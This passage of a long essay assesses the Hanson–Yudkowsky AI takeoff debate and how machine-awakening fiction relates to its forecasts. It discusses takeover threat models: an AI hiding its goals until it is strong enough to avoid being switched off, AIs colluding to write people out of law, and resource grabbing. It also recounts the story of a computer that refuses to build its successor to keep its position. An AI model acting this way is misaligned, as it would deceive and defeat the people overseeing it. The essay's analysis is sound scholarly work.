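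Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step from an AI's abilities to a permanent catastrophe needs its own evidence, including a reason why people would fail to intervene. They also list routes that involve no hidden machine, such as institutions gradually handing over decisions until they can no longer take them back. An AI that people had put in charge would not need to build a secret industry. Neither side spent much time on that possibility in 2008.

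### How far apart the developers are

The industry today gives some evidence on leaks. In February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, Google's best model scored 57 on an index that combines ten tests. Anthropic's best scored 53, OpenAI's 51, and GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, 50. Artificial Analysis, the independent firm behind the index, has since changed the tests, and the version on its *AI Trends* page combines nine, so scores from different months can't be compared, though the order of the companies still can.

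That order keeps changing, and the lead passed from OpenAI to Google to Anthropic within months. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led the index before Google's model came out, two points ahead of Anthropic's best model. By June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led, as yaroslavvb recorded in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026).

Open-weight models show how much spreads beyond these three. Their developers publish the finished weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run and modify them. Epoch AI first estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months. Its later estimate, for the period since January 2026, is four months, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer in some fields. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put the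 lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, and in October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put it at six to seven.

Each lag is the time since a closed model reached the level where the open models are now. The open models may need longer than that to catch up with today's leader. In yaroslavvb's June figures, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months before, but by then the best closed model was at 60.

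Most of the conditions on Hanson's list suggest small gaps. The leading developers use closely related designs. *Gemini Takes the Lead* describes Gemini 3.1 Pro as a mixture-of-experts transformer, a network that uses only some of its parts for each word, and Artificial Analysis tracks the spread of the same design among open-weight models. The main exception is unequal resources, since few companies can afford the largest training runs. That expense also makes a secret basement project much less plausible.

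A real UberTool would not appear in any of these rankings, however, because they cover only models that outsiders can test, and a company following Hanson's business plan would keep its best model to itself.

### The list of December 2008

Some of the futures that Yudkowsky allowed or ruled out in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality" can now be checked against events. Those he ruled out include Hanson's forecast as he understood it, which the table splits into parts. The last row comes from Hanson's own posts.

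| Possible future | Yudkowsky in 2008 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A dull but fast mind improves itself to the level of a very smart human, then takes off | Allowed, and his nightmare | Undecided |
| Programmers push a mind fairly smoothly to average human ability | Allowed but unlikely | Close to what happened, though abilities are very uneven |
| Programmers with deep insight build a mind that changes itself with provable precision | Allowed, and the only safe route he saw | Nobody has done it |
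| A self-improving AI climbs to the level of a very smart human and stops | Ruled out | Undecided |
| Programmers push a mind past very smart humans, and it keeps improving smoothly | Ruled out | Partly happening |
| Many specialized AIs, none as broadly able as a person | Ruled out | Wrong: a few general models lead |
| AIs trade knowledge and skills widely | Ruled out | Mostly right, with people doing the trading |
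| The whole economy of AIs takes off together | Ruled out | Undecided |
| People and companies share in the gains, and growth is steady but much faster | Ruled out | Undecided |
| Brain emulations arrive before other human-level AI | Doubtful | Looks wrong |

Hanson was most clearly wrong on the last point. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* observes that machine learning has progressed much faster than brain uploading, which makes his picture of the future less relevant than it was in 2008. He had thought emulations only somewhat more likely to come first, so this error should not count too heavily against him.

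The row on specialized AIs is harder to attribute to Hanson. Yudkowsky warned that he might be criticizing a "straw misrepresentation", and in his reply Hanson defended the trading of knowledge and skills but did not address specialization. Longterm Wiki quotes Yudkowsky as later saying that "Robin did not think something like GPT-3 should exist". The best support for this in the debate is Hanson's remark that it was "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. Language models came close to doing that, which counts against him. But in the comments on the same post, he also told Yudkowsky that any AI project would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage", which accurately describes training on the world's text.

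*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an essay that scored the debate's predictions roughly fifteen years after it began, calls Hanson the clear winner on trade. Developers settled on neural networks, and mostly on the transformer, so an improvement to the transformer can help with speech, images and text. They routinely build what one network has learned into another. They can also average the weights of two image generators and get a sensible mixture of both.

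The essay is a little generous here. Averaging weights works best when both models descend from the same original, and Yudkowsky had made an exception for closely related AIs. He was more clearly wrong about the need for "a special language designed just for sharing knowledge". Ordinary language is enough, because a developer can train one model on text written by another, even if the two models differ internally. The barrier he described between AIs and human brains remains. People use the models, but nobody has transferred an improvement from one into a person's brain.

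Overall, the essay gives Hanson a slight advantage, partly because computing power mattered more than Yudkowsky expected. In 2008 Yudkowsky suspected that a mind roughly as formidable as a human's could run on a desktop computer of that time, or perhaps one from 1996. A reader objected that the essay interprets Hanson's predictions in ways Hanson would not have accepted. Any scoring that relies on Yudkowsky's summary of Hanson has the same problem.

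The fifth row, on smooth improvement past very smart humans, is the most awkward for Yudkowsky. Models now do mathematics better than nearly everyone, and they keep improving without an explosion. He has two defenses. One is that the models are still worse than people at some easy things, so they have not passed the human level in every area. The other is that he was describing a mind with no insight into its own workings, whereas these models do a growing share of AI research. Both defenses get weaker with each new generation of models that arrives at the expected pace.

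The undecided rows are undecided because no AI yet runs its own development. Developers have stayed close together while people set the direction and every company waits months for its training runs. Whether they would stay close in a much faster race depends on how quickly followers could copy the leader. In 2011 Hanson agreed that one project is more likely to pull away if AI improves faster while everything else keeps its old speed.

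Faster growth could greatly widen the leader's advantage, even if the followers' delay stayed the same. If followers are always four months behind and capability doubles once a year, the leader is about 26% ahead. If capability doubles every week, the same delay makes the leader more than 100,000 times as capable. To stay within 26%, followers would have to copy each advance in just over two days, but training a large model alone currently takes them weeks or months.

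## Machine awakening stories and their contact with the forecasts

Long before Good wrote his paper, readers knew stories about machines that outgrow their makers, and by 2008 most people had seen one at the cinema. In the usual plot, people build a machine for a practical purpose, it unexpectedly becomes a mind, and it takes charge before they can switch it off. Ascher (1962), in *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, traced the idea that machines might become conscious and turn on people to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). Another of her examples is Hamilton's "The Metal Giants" (1926), in which a scientist makes a metal brain conscious by passing "T-waves" through it. While he is away, it starts building giants three hundred feet high to conquer the world.

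The stories in this table all involve thinking machines that gain great power, but they differ in whether the machine improves itself.

| Story | What wakes | How fast | Does it improve itself? | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John W. Campbell, "The Last Evolution" (1932) | Nothing, since the machines can already think | During a war with alien invaders | Yes, machines design better machines | Beings of pure force drive off the invaders, too late to save humanity |
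| Campbell, "The Machine" (1935) | A thinking machine that its makers built on purpose | Slowly, then faster and faster | Yes, this is its assigned task | It leaves Earth so that people will learn to look after themselves |
| Fredric Brown, "Answer" (1954) | All the computers on 96 billion planets, joined together | At the throw of a switch | No | It announces that there is now a God and kills the man who tries to turn it off |
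| Arthur C. Clarke, "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1964) | The world's telephone network | Overnight | No, though it learns | The engineers find that they can't shut it down |
| Robert Heinlein, *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) | The main computer of a lunar colony | After years of added parts | No | It helps the colonists win independence, then falls silent |
| Thomas Ryan, *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) | A student's program for breaking into computers | Over about three years | Yes, by learning and by taking over more machines | The military attacks it, and the ending hints that it survives |
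| *The Terminator* (1984) and *Terminator 2* (1991) | Skynet, an American defense system | In 25 days, according to the second film | It learns, but neither film describes it redesigning itself | It starts a nuclear war, which the heroes of the second film try to prevent |
| Vernor Vinge, *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) | An ancient intelligence in an archive that researchers open | Over days, with most of the change at the very end | Yes, in new machines | An equally ancient weapon stops it, at terrible cost |

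### Waking by size

In the stories by Brown, Clarke and Heinlein, the machine wakes because it has become big enough. Clarke's engineers work out that satellites have just joined the world's telephone exchanges into a system with more switches than a brain has neurons. Heinlein's narrator, a computer repairman, says the authorities on the Moon kept attaching new equipment to their computer, Mike, who woke up once he had about one and a half times as many components as a person has neurons.

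People do all the building in these three stories, and none of them intends to make a mind. The machine does not use its new intelligence to make itself smarter. Mike doesn't want to rule anyone; he is lonely and likes jokes, and he joins the revolution mostly for company. HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Colossus, the defense computer of a 1966 novel, are better-known examples of machines that turn on people.

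Skynet comes closer to the forecast. In *Terminator 2*, it goes into service on August 4, 1997, learns "at a geometric rate", and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on August 29. Its operators panic and try to pull the plug, and it fights back. Twenty-five days falls within the hours to weeks that writers of the 2000s called a hard takeoff. But learning at a geometric rate grows by the same factor in every period, like compound interest, so it doesn't run away in the sense Yudkowsky's forecast required. The sudden event in the film is the awakening that this learning leads to.

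In the forecasts of the 2000s, a seed AI could go through the whole process of self-improvement without becoming conscious, as long as it got better at design. A story about a network that wakes up when it reaches a certain size therefore resembles the forecasts in speed and outcome, but has a different cause.

### The few stories of self-redesign

Thirty years before Good's paper, Campbell's "The Machine" attributed a machine's intelligence to recursive self-improvement. The inhabitants of a distant planet build thinking machines and give one of them the task of making a better thinking machine. It improves itself slowly at first, then more and more rapidly. Campbell covers this in a few sentences of background, because the story is about people's dependence on the machine. It has come to Earth and done everything for people until they have forgotten how to do anything for themselves, and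 it leaves for their own good.

By February 1935, a pulp magazine had printed the first two of the forecast's six claims, self-improvement and runaway feedback. Campbell gave no reason to expect strong feedback and did not explain how the machine improved itself.

Ryan's P-1 is closer to a seed AI in one respect, since it begins as a fairly stupid program. Gregory Burgess, a student, writes it to get into other people's computers and avoid detection. It escapes his control and spreads over telephone lines, becoming more intelligent as it acquires memory and processing time. This closely resembles Yudkowsky's example of hardware overhang, in which an AI takes over the internet's badly defended computers. However, Yudkowsky didn't need the novel to think of this, because in 1988 the Morris worm, a real program with no intelligence, had spread to thousands of computers on the early internet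 in about a day.

### What computer stories were mostly about

Ascher, who taught mathematics and physics at Ithaca College, wrote her survey for the trade magazine *Computers and Automation*. She found that conscious machines turning on their makers no longer seemed to be "a major theme". She suggested that robots had taken over that role because computers in stories could rarely move, and that Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, which forbid robots to harm people, had then made fictional robots obedient.

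In most of the stories Ascher discussed, people are responsible for what goes wrong. In one, chaos follows when the programmers of a railroad's scheduling computer leave out a minor detail. In another, "The Maker of Computing Machines", an inventor gives a series of computers goals and the ability to change them, and realizes only as they invent new weapons that the next series will also need the goal of benevolence. In Ascher's account the computers never awaken, and the story fairly summarizes what the Singularity Institute worried about forty years later.

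Her survey was selective, and she didn't count how often each theme appeared. Still, it is some evidence that Good wasn't only repeating an already widespread plot. He finished the first draft of his paper four months after her article came out.

### Good and the machine that kept its job

Good read science fiction. Just after the passage on the intelligence explosion, he remarked that it was curious how seldom anyone made "this point" outside science fiction, and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." He may have meant the explosion itself or the need to keep the machine under control, which he had mentioned in the previous sentence. Either way, he knew that storytellers had already made the point. A few paragraphs later, he called his remarks "worthy of emphasis outside of science fiction", apparently expecting readers to find them fanciful.

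Right after the sentence about taking science fiction seriously, he mentioned a story about a machine that refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. He gave no title or author, and his three references for the intelligence explosion are all to his own writings. The most likely candidate is "The Day of Reckoning" by Jackson W. Granholm, published in Computers and Automation in July 1956.

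Granholm's story takes place at a research institute that has just finished its first successful month with SUPERVAC, the largest and fastest digital computer in the world. Dr. Reebe proposes that people let computers take over the work of designing computers. He wants SUPERVAC to design its own successor and then go on to the best computer possible. His team turns the requirements into equations, and graduate students turn the equations into code. At ten in the morning, with reporters watching from the balcony, the staff give the machine its problem: "Describe the detailed design of your own superior successor!"

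SUPERVAC works for twelve and a half hours, stopping more and more often to recheck its data. Then it prints "RECKON HAVE EXCELLENT POSITION HERE. NOT WISH RELINQUISH IT AT THIS TIME" and switches itself off. Ptak (2011), who came across the story while reading old issues of the magazine, compared the refusal to that of Herman Melville's clerk Bartleby, who "would prefer not to".

The plot closely fits Good's description, including the joke about a job, and Good published an article in the same magazine in 1959. He probably meant Granholm's story, but he left no reference, and other writers could easily have had the same idea.

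If he did mean that story, he probably didn't get the idea of the intelligence explosion from it. The oldest of his three references is a book review from 1951, five years before SUPERVAC. He brought the story up only as an objection to his argument.

### A critical size

A passage in Good's 1959 lecture for IBM resembles the awakening plot more closely than anything in his famous paper. Good thought that a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it was "somewhere near to the critical size". He therefore expected "a very short transition period" between having no good machines and having large numbers of excellent ones. He thought simulating intelligence on ordinary computers was especially important because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

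Good's lecture forecasts a sudden change at a threshold of size, five years before Clarke's telephone network and seven before Heinlein's Mike. It doesn't mention fiction, but it discusses the number of neurons in the brain and how they might work together in large groups, so Good had scientific reasons to think size mattered. He may also have had Turing in mind. In 1950 Turing compared minds to atomic piles and asked whether a machine could be made "super-critical", so that one idea put into it would lead to many more. Yudkowsky's comparison with Fermi's pile belongs to this line of thought, which came from physics.

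### The adviser to *2001*

Good's influence on fiction is clearer than fiction's influence on him. Stanley Kubrick consulted him about computers for *2001* (1968), and Clarke named Good in the novel he wrote alongside the film. In the novel, Good and Marvin Minsky, another adviser on the film, show in the 1980s how to generate neural networks automatically to suit any learning program. People can then grow an artificial brain much as a human brain develops, without understanding in detail how it works.

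HAL is therefore partly the machine Good described in his 1965 paper, a trained neural network. But HAL doesn't design a better computer, which is what made Good's machine important, and an astronaut manages to disconnect him. The film doesn't depict an intelligence explosion, although Good, who had named the idea, advised on it.

### Vinge's problem as a novelist

Vinge wrote both stories and forecasts, and the two are hard to separate. His story "Bookworm, Run!" appeared in March 1966 in *Analog*, which Campbell had edited since the late 1930s. It is about a chimpanzee whose direct link to a computer makes him far more intelligent. Vinge never wrote the obvious sequel, about the first human to get the same treatment. When he tried something similar, Campbell's rejection letter began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

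Campbell objected that an author can't invent the thoughts of someone much more intelligent than the author. Vinge came to believe that the same limit applied to forecasting, because people who could not imagine such minds could not predict a world in which those minds made the decisions.

His later fiction contains a series of ways around the problem:

- **A slow machine.** In "True Names" (1981), hackers in a shared virtual world deal with a mysterious figure called the Mailman, who always takes a long time to answer. It turns out to be a government security program that somebody left running and that has grown into a mind, but one too slow to hold a conversation.
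- **A gap in the record.** The characters in *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) have spent the crucial years in bubbles where time stands still. They come out to find the human race gone, and they can only guess at what happened.
- **Different physics.** In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, the laws of nature limit intelligence in most of the galaxy. Minds can grow without limit only in its outermost region, which lets Vinge keep human beings at the center of the story.

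The prologue of *A Fire Upon the Deep* is probably the closest fiction comes to the takeoff that Yudkowsky described in 2008. Both involve secrecy, acceleration and a single winner. In the prologue, researchers at an isolated laboratory follow instructions from an old archive and believe they are in control. The being they have brought to life grows unnoticed in their machines, and each hour feels longer to it than all the time before. By the time they try to flee, it is almost ready to spread between the stars. However, most of its power comes from an earlier existence billions of years ago, so it is recovering old designs at least as much as inventing new ones.

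### The essay of 1993

In March 1993, at a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor, Vinge presented his forecast. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four ways this might happen: computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, close links between people and computers that make the users superhumanly intelligent, and biological improvements to human intelligence.

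Vinge quoted Good's argument in full and thought Good had "captured the essence of the runaway" but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Good had hoped for a docile machine, but Vinge replied that it would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

Vinge also wrote that science fiction writers had perhaps "felt the first concrete impact", because they try to describe in detail what technology may do. They could once set their wildest ideas millions of years in the future, but now they found that careful extrapolation led to something unknowable quite soon, like "an opaque wall across the future". His evidence was that writers who tried to see past a certain point had failed, as he had with his sequel. He did not offer the stories themselves as evidence that the machines would come.

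Vinge thought the triggering event would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers, whom he imagined saying, "But all our previous models were catatonic! We were just tweaking some parameters". If computers were connected everywhere by then, he wrote, it might seem "as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened". He said he had only analogies for what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" later, the best of them being the rise of humankind.

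This passage presents the awakening plot as a forecast. Vinge partly argues for it elsewhere in the essay. He expected the software to take many false starts, so that self-aware machines would arrive only after computers had become considerably more powerful than brains. A program that finally worked would then immediately have plenty of spare computing power, which is the later argument from hardware overhang. That argument supports a rapid rise once a program works, but it doesn't explain why earlier versions would have been catatonic rather than merely bad.

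Vinge took the essay's shortest timescale from fiction. He wrote that the change might happen "in the blink of an eye", and referred readers to Greg Bear's "Blood Music" (1983) for a picture of major changes within hours. In Bear's story, a biologist makes intelligent cells out of his own blood and injects them into himself, and they rebuild him from the inside and spread. Because such cells can multiply and rearrange living tissue without anyone building a chip factory, the story is a poor guide to how quickly a computer could change the world.

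Nine of the essay's thirty numbered sources are works of fiction. To support the claim that awareness of the coming change had spread from the 1960s to the 1980s, Vinge cited his own story "Bookworm, Run!", a magazine column he wrote, the story "Blood Music", and a novel by the Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén. *The Tale of the Big Computer* (Alfven, 1966) is a history of the world as a later age might write it. In the novel, computers become dominant "generation after generation" after a long period of cooperation with people, with no sudden awakening.

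Other parts of the essay owe little to stories about rebellious computers. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to a single human insight. He also predicted that, if he was wrong, computers would stop improving because nobody could automate the complicated work of designing them, and nothing would ever "wake up". He thought that linking people more closely to machines was probably an easier route to superhuman intelligence than AI.

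### What Yudkowsky took from Vinge

Yudkowsky has written that he read Vinge's *True Names and Other Dangers* (1987) as a teenager. The collection reprints "Bookworm, Run!" with comments in which Vinge tells the story of Campbell's letter and concludes that human history will reach "a kind of singularity" when people create intelligences greater than their own. Yudkowsky said that by the end of that page he knew what he would do with his life. A nonfiction passage in a book of science fiction thus prompted the decision that led to the Singularity Institute.

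In his 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity", Eliezer Yudkowsky called the minds beyond the Singularity "Powers", Vernor Vinge's name for them in *A Fire Upon the Deep*. The Singularity Institute also took the word "Singularity" from Vinge. One of its later research programs, "Vingean reflection", studied how an AI could trust a successor more intelligent than itself without being able to predict the successor's actions.

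In his 1996 essay, Yudkowsky imagined AIs doubling the speed of their own computers in ever-shorter steps, the same series that Solomonoff had published in 1985. This mathematics did not come from Vinge's essay, which contains only the general statement that more intelligent minds would create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale", without a rate or equation.

In a short 2007 essay, "Three Major Singularity Schools", Yudkowsky separated Vinge's claim that nobody can predict a future shaped by minds smarter than human from Good's claim that intelligence feeds back on itself. He warned that people who mixed the two could contradict themselves. His own scenario, in which an AI orders proteins by mail and builds nanotechnology, was open to the same charge, because it is a prediction of what a far more intelligent mind would do. He usually answered that he could predict where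 such a mind would end up without predicting each step, as a weak chess player can predict that a grandmaster will win.

Vinge clearly influenced what Yudkowsky chose to work on and gave him much of his early vocabulary. Vinge's influence on the forecast of a takeoff within hours or weeks is less clear. Yudkowsky had read a novel in which almost exactly that happens, and it probably made some impression on him, but he defended the timescale by citing the speed of processors and the evolution of the brain.

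### Likeness without a trail

Critics have sometimes inferred influence from likeness alone. One example is the public lecture *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* by Yorick Wilks (2019), a British researcher who studied computers and language. Wilks argued that science fiction was one of the motives behind *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed many of Yudkowsky's ideas. Bostrom describes an AI that cooperates while it is weak and strikes without warning once it is strong enough. Wilks found it hard not to see HAL behind this, since HAL was good at everything, was the only one of its kind, and had a fixed goal unknown to the crew.

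The likeness between HAL and Bostrom's superintelligence is real but looser than Wilks suggested. HAL isn't the only one of its kind, since mission control has an identical computer on Earth, and that computer's disagreement is the first sign that HAL may have made a mistake. HAL also doesn't become more intelligent, wait until it is strong enough to win, or try to take over anything beyond its spaceship. Wilks himself traced the idea of superintelligence to Good and to a warning Turing gave in 1951. Both are more direct sources for Bostrom than the film, whose HAL already owed something to Good.

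The forecasters knew that their ideas could look like science fiction. The Singularity Institute dismissed the "robot rebellion", in which AIs come to resent their low status, as "the stuff of science fiction", and said it was interested in analysis, "not storytelling". It argued that the more plausible danger was an AI that bore no malice but needed the same scarce resources as people. In a 2007 post against what he called generalizing from fictional evidence, Yudkowsky complained that people begin discussions of AI by bringing up *The Matrix* or *The Terminator*, as if a scriptwriter's choices were observations that a theory had to explain.

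## Which parts repeat the stories and which have arguments of their own

Nearly every part of the takeoff forecast has a counterpart in older fiction, including parts that the forecasters argued for at length. Pointing out that something sounds like HAL or Skynet therefore doesn't settle much. It is more useful to ask four questions about each part:

1. Did a story contain the idea before the forecasters did?
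2. Did they acknowledge the story?
3. Does their stated argument lead to the claim for someone who has never heard the story?
4. Is the claim more specific than the argument supports?

Dates and acknowledgments can show where a writer may have found an idea, but not whether it is true. The argument for the idea matters more, and so does whether it supports the whole claim. When a claim includes details that the argument doesn't support, a familiar plot is a likely source of them.

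### How a story can be right and still mislead

An idea that began in fiction can still be true. In 1932 the physicist Leo Szilard read *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells's 1914 novel describing atomic bombs, and a year later he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The reaction would work just as well if Wells had never written the novel.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, goes further and credits science fiction with "predictive value for discontinuous change". Its examples are cyberspace, social media and the attention economy, which writers explored before they existed. But the review picked these successes in hindsight, and measuring predictive value would require counting science fiction's many failures too. The review is more convincing when it recommends stories as a way to think about breaks from trend that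 a fitted curve can't show.

Stories mislead mostly through their detail. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely the Soviet Union was both to invade Poland and to break off relations with the United States. The second group gave the higher probability, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. An invasion makes the break easier to imagine, but it is also one more thing that has to happen. If each of the forecast's six claims had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, all six together would have a 26% chance.

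Yudkowsky had described this problem himself in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), where he argued that a storyteller has to choose one sequence of events and fill in every detail, and can never write "I don't know". To show what an honest forecast would look like as fiction, he invented a hero who carries a weapon aboard an alien ship. The weapon has a 30% probability of being a titanium sword, 20% of being an iron crowbar and 45% of being a black disc from Stonehenge. *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, traces his phrase for the problem to a talk he gave in 2003.

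People then give all these details a short name, such as *The Matrix*, and ask whether that scenario will happen. Yudkowsky thought this skipped nearly all the work of finding evidence for it. In his made-up figures, a possibility this detailed needs 98 bits of evidence before it is worth considering. Each bit halves the number of possibilities, so 98 bits would leave about one in 3 × 10²⁹.

Yudkowsky caught himself making the same mistake. Someone had cited a character in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* as evidence that connecting brains to computers wouldn't increase intelligence much. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, and only then remembered that the character was fictional. Institutions do this too. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, the literary scholar Kanta Dihal mentions a 100-page US Navy report that refers to Asimov's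 Laws of Robotics, which she calls a storytelling device.

Yudkowsky's own scenario, in which an AI orders proteins by mail and builds nanotechnology, also follows a single line through the future. He had a defense, which he gave in December 2008. He tried to reduce the case for a hard takeoff to slogans that would fit on a T-shirt, to check that it didn't depend on every detail being right. He came up with three:

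- Computers get better quickly even though people design them, so what happens when computers do the research?
- Human brains are very similar to chimpanzee brains, and yet humans are far more powerful.
- Human brains are only four times as large as chimpanzee brains, while an AI might suddenly get a thousand times as much hardware.

He argued that any one of these might be enough. Having several possible explanations makes a conclusion more likely than having only one, even if offering alternatives sounds unsure.

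That is correct, but the three slogans all assume that more or better thinking keeps producing gains, so they could all fail together. They are also alternative routes only to the hard takeoff. For the forecast to come true, the AI must also pull away from its rivals and turn its lead into power. Luuk lays out a fast catastrophe as a chain of six conditions, from the existence of a superintelligent agent through knowledge and control to misuse. The chain branches at some points, but most of the conditions must hold on every route.

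### The forecast, part by part

| Part of the forecast | In fiction first? | Did forecasters credit fiction? | Does it have its own argument? | Does it go beyond the argument? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-redesign loop | Yes, in Campbell's "The Machine" | Good did, in general terms | Yes | Only in treating a runaway as certain |
| Threshold at human level | Not clearly; the stories have thresholds of size | No | Yes, but a weak one | Yes |
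| Days or hours | Yes | Vinge did, Yudkowsky didn't | For a fast rise, but not for those figures | Yes |
| A single machine | Yes, very often | No | Yes | Yes |
| Quiet growth, then a sudden burst | Yes, in *A Fire Upon the Deep* | No | For hiding its aims more than its growth | Yes |
| A small team racing to build the good one first | Partly, since fiction is full of lone inventors | No | Only if most of the other parts hold | Yes |
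| Waking into consciousness | Yes | Vinge wrote of computers that "wake up" | No | The Singularity Institute did without it |
| Hatred of humans | Yes | The Institute called it science fiction | No | The Institute put indifference in its place |

The self-improvement loop is the idea that most clearly appeared in fiction first, but the argument for it depends least on fiction. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), a hostile survey of AI speculation, traces runaway AI to John von Neumann, who considered the idea in the mid-1940s and rejected it. Campbell had published it in a story a decade earlier. Good's argument relies on neither of them, and readers who don't know the stories can still follow it and see that it doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion.

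The idea of a threshold at human level has an argument behind it that doesn't come from fiction. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, suggested that humans are "the first and possibly dumbest species capable of producing a technological civilization". Evolution raised intelligence slowly, and civilization began almost as soon as a species was capable of it, so humans are probably near the bottom of the range of minds that can build one. This is a good reason to think that minds could be much more intelligent than ours, and that something important happens at about our level, but it doesn't show that a program becomes able to redesign itself at the same point.

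The 2010 paper is a useful check on the debate about speed, because the Institute wrote it for readers who hadn't followed the blog. It gives no estimate in hours or weeks. Yudkowsky and colleagues weighed improvements that help produce more improvements against diminishing returns, and concluded that an explosion "may be sudden", meaning faster than researchers and policymakers could develop safety measures. The argument supports little more than that. More exact claims came from processor speeds, from Hanson's summaries or, in Vinge's case, from a short story about intelligent blood cells.

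Yudkowsky's other reason to expect a very short takeoff was what he called "magic". In 1900, people who thought about the future might have predicted flying machines or gigantic engines, but hardly anyone would have predicted nanotechnology. In *Recursion, Magic*, he argued that a mind smarter than his would find shortcuts he couldn't imagine, so he should expect its progress to surprise him. If the mind is looking for speed, most of the surprises should make it faster than expected. This argument works for a mind that is already much better than people at finding shortcuts, but the dispute is about how quickly an AI would get to that point.

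The idea of a single superintelligence matters more in a film, which needs a villain, than in a forecast. Wilks asked how Bostrom could know there would be only one, and why several shouldn't cooperate, since cooperating well seems to be a mark of intelligence. Yudkowsky argued for a single winner because he thought different AIs would find it hard to share what they learned, but events have mostly gone against that argument. But he also feared AIs that cooperated. In comments on two of Hanson's posts, he wrote that a whole population of AIs could easily agree to write people out of the legal system, because people would be slow, defenseless and of no economic use.

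Hanson answered that AIs would need property rights and courts to keep the peace among themselves, and would not want to damage those institutions by robbing humans. He didn't think AIs could easily get rid of humans and keep the institutions. Yudkowsky thought they could if they were able to read each other's source code. Neither had evidence about how AIs bargain.

In the story of quiet growth followed by a burst, an AI hides both what it wants and how capable it has become. The 2010 paper has a simple argument for why an AI might hide what it wants. An AI with harmful goals might imitate a safe one until it was powerful, because it couldn't pursue those goals if people destroyed it. Wilks saw HAL behind the version in Bostrom's book, but the argument requires only an AI that has goals, knows that people can switch it off, and can plan ahead. It applies even if everybody is watching the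 AI grow. The claim that an AI could grow unnoticed in a basement is separate, and depends on the AI needing little hardware, which hasn't been true of the leading systems.

Hanson most distrusted the part of the story in which a small team races to build the good AI first. On 7 December he wrote that the scenario was "quite flattering to Einstein wannabes", because it made people with deep insights far more valuable than they had ever been. He also asked why Yudkowsky couldn't share his revolutionary clues, if he had any.

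If the first self-improving AI decides everything, it matters a great deal who builds it, and that is an argument for some kind of race. The 2010 paper added that a worldwide treaty against such machines would be hard to enforce because they would be so useful. But this gives no reason to think that a careful team could win. Yudkowsky himself held that a dangerous AI needed only shallow insights, while a safe one needed deep insight, so the careful team has a harder job than its rivals and has to finish sooner. Small groups often manage this in stories. By 2010 the Institute was describing its role more modestly, saying that it was too small to do all the research and hoped to get other people started.

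The Singularity Institute's argument does not depend on the last two parts in the table. In a thought experiment from December 2008, Yudkowsky imagined programmers who understood consciousness well enough to guarantee that their AI had none. He still supposed that the AI would have unlimited power, so on his account a machine could take over the world without becoming conscious.

Yudkowsky and colleagues describe an AI that is indifferent to people rather than hateful. Their example is an AI that harvests all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy for some purpose of its own. Wilks complained that Bostrom never explains why a superintelligence would be hostile, and suggested that it might revere its makers, as people have worshipped theirs. The argument from indifference answers this complaint, because an AI could be dangerous without being hostile. Grba makes a similar mistake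 in objecting that a program with a fixed goal would have no reason to make domination its ultimate purpose. Domination would only have to be useful for the goal the program already had.

But the argument from indifference also has a gap, because an AI would want all the available energy only if its goal had no natural stopping point. The paper says that many AIs will come to maximize some goal, citing the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, but an AI with a modest task and no interest in doing it perfectly would have much less reason to compete with anyone.

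### The quarrel over drama

Hanson thought people would find the forecast convincing for reasons unrelated to its truth. In "Abstract/Distant Future Bias", a post of 26 November 2008, he drew on an article in *Science* by the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope. They reported that people think more abstractly about things that are far away in time or space, unlikely, or socially distant. Students were more confident that an experiment would confirm a theory when they expected the experiment to happen further in the future. When a lecture was a long way off, people cared more about whether it sounded interesting and less about whether the time was convenient.

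Thinking of something as distant in one way also leads people to think of it as distant in other ways. Hanson argued that people who picture the far future will therefore tend to imagine a worldwide conflict with a united and alien "them", and will be too confident about it. They will overlook the possibility of "trillions of quirky future creatures" who enjoy simple pleasures and mostly get along. He added that this bias doesn't rule out such a conflict.

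Yudkowsky answered that if people are biased toward a picture of the future with nine features, they neglect futures that lack at least one of them. This doesn't imply that the real future lacks all nine, which would be just as detailed a prediction. Hanson replied that the bias seems to apply more than once, so people give each new element that fits the picture somewhat more credence than it deserves.

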